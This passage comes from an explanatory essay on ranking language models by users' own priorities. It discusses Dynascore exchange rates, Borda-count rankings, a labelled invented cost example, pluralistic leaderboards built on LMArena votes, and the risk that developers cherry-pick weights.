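| T5 and ALBERT | 2.59 | 7.02 | 2.71 |
| ALBERT and BERT | 1.90 | 4.00 | 2.11 |
| BERT and FastText | 15.39 | 4.35 | 0.28 |
| FastText and the constant answer | 17.39 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The mean is 2.42 GB per point, so saving a gigabyte is worth 0.41 points of performance before weighting. Almost two-thirds of that mean comes from the pair of RoBERTa and T5. RoBERTa performs better than T5 and uses less memory, so choosing between them involves no trade-off, but the formula takes the absolute value and counts the pair as one anyway. Removing T5 from the table would make a gigabyte worth 1.48 points, more than three times as much, even though no user's needs had changed.

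The rate also varies between tasks. On the sentence task, where ALBERT and T5 are only 0.13 points apart in performance, the same calculation makes a gigabyte of memory worth about 0.08 points. It's hard to see why memory should be worth five times as much to someone classifying sentiment. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that adding models changes the scores and that the cutoff for ignoring tiny performance gaps can affect the ranking. They describe the rates as a starting point for users to adjust. But a slider multiplies the default rate, so users need to know that rate to get the trade-off they want.

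Here too, high scores on some metrics can make up for low scores on others. A baseline that always gives the same answer gets 100 for both fairness and robustness, because changing the input never changes its output. On sentiment analysis, this raises its overall score to 57.9, above FastText's 57.4, although FastText performs 17 points better.

Ma and colleagues didn't combine Dynascores across tasks, arguing that correlations between some tasks would bias the total. Dynascore can therefore help users choose a model for one task, but not decide how much weight to give translation relative to dialogue.

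### Ranking by a user's priorities

Rofin and colleagues trained seven small language models on GLUE and ranked them for an imagined user who gave performance a weight of 0.4, and efficiency and fairness 0.3 each. They used the Borda count, which adds up each model's ranks, so they didn't need exchange rates between metrics.

DeBERTa had the best average performance but didn't win any of the rankings that accounted for the user's priorities. With group weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, DistilBERT came first when the researchers split each group's weight among its measurements. ALBERT came first with the same weights when they ranked the models within each group and then combined the three rankings. The best model for a user therefore depends on the method of combining the measurements as well as on the weights.

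Rofin and colleagues suggest that Dynascore's rankings stay closer to performance because performance makes up half of the score. Their own efficiency figures, which include run time and estimated carbon emissions, come from training the models. These figures matter less to someone who downloads a trained model and pays mainly to run it.

### An invented example with two users

The following figures are invented. Each task score is the percentage of a model's outputs that the user's staff can use without changes. A publisher needs 900 translations and 100 summaries a month. A usable translation saves it $2 of work, and a usable summary saves $1. An online shop needs 60,000 answers to questions and 40,000 chat replies, and each usable one saves $0.50. An unusable output saves nothing.

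| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 80 | 90 | 66 |
| Summaries | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Question answering | 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Dialogue | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Mean task score | 80 | 75 | 73 |
| Cost per 1,000 outputs | $60 | $40 | $5 |
| Publisher's monthly saving, after costs | $1,460 | **$1,650** | $1,257 |
| Shop's monthly saving, after costs | $34,000 | $31,000 | **$37,700** |

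The publisher's saving with model B, for example, is

900 × 0.90 × $2 + 100 × 0.70 × $1 − $40 = $1,650

Model A has the highest mean, but it isn't the best choice for either user. The publisher should choose B because most of its work is translation. The shop should choose C, even though C has the lowest mean. A would give the shop 3,600 more usable outputs a month than C, worth $1,800, but would cost $5,500 more.

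A weighted sum is valid here because each usable output saves a fixed amount, regardless of the others. That might not be true in practice. If the shop lost customers whenever too many chat replies were bad, it might require a dialogue score of at least 75. Only A would qualify, and the shop would give up $3,700 a month because C fell one point short. Before accepting that loss, the shop should check whether C missed the threshold by chance.

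### One ranking for people who disagree

The operators of a public leaderboard can't ask every visitor for a budget. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) propose a single ranking whose top places include a language model to suit each large group of users. They have in mind LMArena, the voting site also known as Chatbot Arena. LMArena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving each language model one quality score and predicting the result of a comparison from the difference between the two models' scores.

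Their example has six models, a to f. Suppose 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% have exactly the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so someone who tries the top three will see a, b and c, which are the three worst models for 40% of users. The researchers also construct a second population in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every pair of models gets the same result as in the first population, so the Bradley–Terry ranking can't distinguish the two.

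The proposed remedy is local stability. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k inside. A ranking is stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on are each locally stable. In the first population, the ranking fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three models, a, b and c. Moving f up to second place makes the ranking stable.

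Haghtalab and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on LMArena votes for 20 models. They created clusters of users around the rankings for the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within a cluster largely agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed at the top four and top five. With more disagreement it failed only at the top five, and with the most disagreement it didn't fail. The researchers' own two methods passed in every case.

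The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For full rankings it limits the dissatisfied share to roughly 64/k, which is no limit at all for the first 64 places. The method also has to choose which pairs of models each user compares, so it can't simply rerank old votes. Even with a stable list, a visitor has to try several of the top models to find one that suits them. The list is a better shortlist for a mixed public, but a translator with known needs would learn more from a translation test.

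### Can users state their weights?

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists 12 mistakes, and the experiments on ranges suggest that even careful methods only partly correct for one of them. This is a serious objection to asking visitors for percentages.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking people how much they would pay for an improvement, such as cutting a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds with everything else unchanged. Researchers could also infer preferences from which models people use. But companies seldom publish usage data, and people may choose a model without knowing the alternatives.

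Many decisions don't need precise weights. In the invented example, C beats B for the shop on both relevant tasks and on cost. It also beats A as long as a usable output saves less than about $1.53. The shop's manager may not know whether the figure is $0.40 or $0.70, but C is the best choice either way. *Multi-criteria analysis* similarly notes that members of a group can sometimes agree on an option without agreeing on the weights. Users can therefore start with a rough guess and check how wrong it would have to be to change their choice.

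### Are metric points benefits?

The invented scores count usable outputs, whereas real benchmarks report BLEU, ROUGE and F1. A publisher can say what a usable translation is worth but probably not what a point of BLEU is worth, because the same BLEU gain could mean many more usable translations or no more. Custom weights also don't correct a metric's errors. If good paraphrases get low ROUGE scores, giving summarisation a higher weight increases the effect of that error on the total.

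This objection seems right, and it limits what sliders on a leaderboard can do. Users can avoid the problem by running two or three shortlisted models on a sample of their own documents and counting the usable results. With 100 documents and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the publisher could probably distinguish B from C in translation but could not reliably distinguish B from A. Price and speed are easier to include because they already come in useful units.

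### Do custom rankings invite cherry-picking?

If developers can choose the weights, they can search for a set that ranks their own model first. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of 22 SuperGLUE systems could win in head-to-head votes under some choice of task weights. T5 could win if two results each had half the weight and the others had none. In the invented example, each model's developer could advertise a ranking with their model first, because A has the highest mean, B suits the publisher and C suits the shop.

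Fixed weights don't prevent manipulation either. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that private testing and selective disclosure can distort ordinary leaderboards. Users choosing a model for their own work have no reason to cheat, but manipulation becomes a danger when a seller chooses the weights and presents the result as a general ranking.

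Buyers can protect themselves by fixing the weights before they see the results. The Government Analysis Function describes this approach for tenders, where the buyer completes the scoring model before considering the options. Because the buyer doesn't yet know the range of results, they have to define the ends of each scale, such as the lowest acceptable translation quality and the best that seems feasible. Leaderboard organizers can do something similar by publishing default weights before accepting submissions and marking any ranking that uses different ones.
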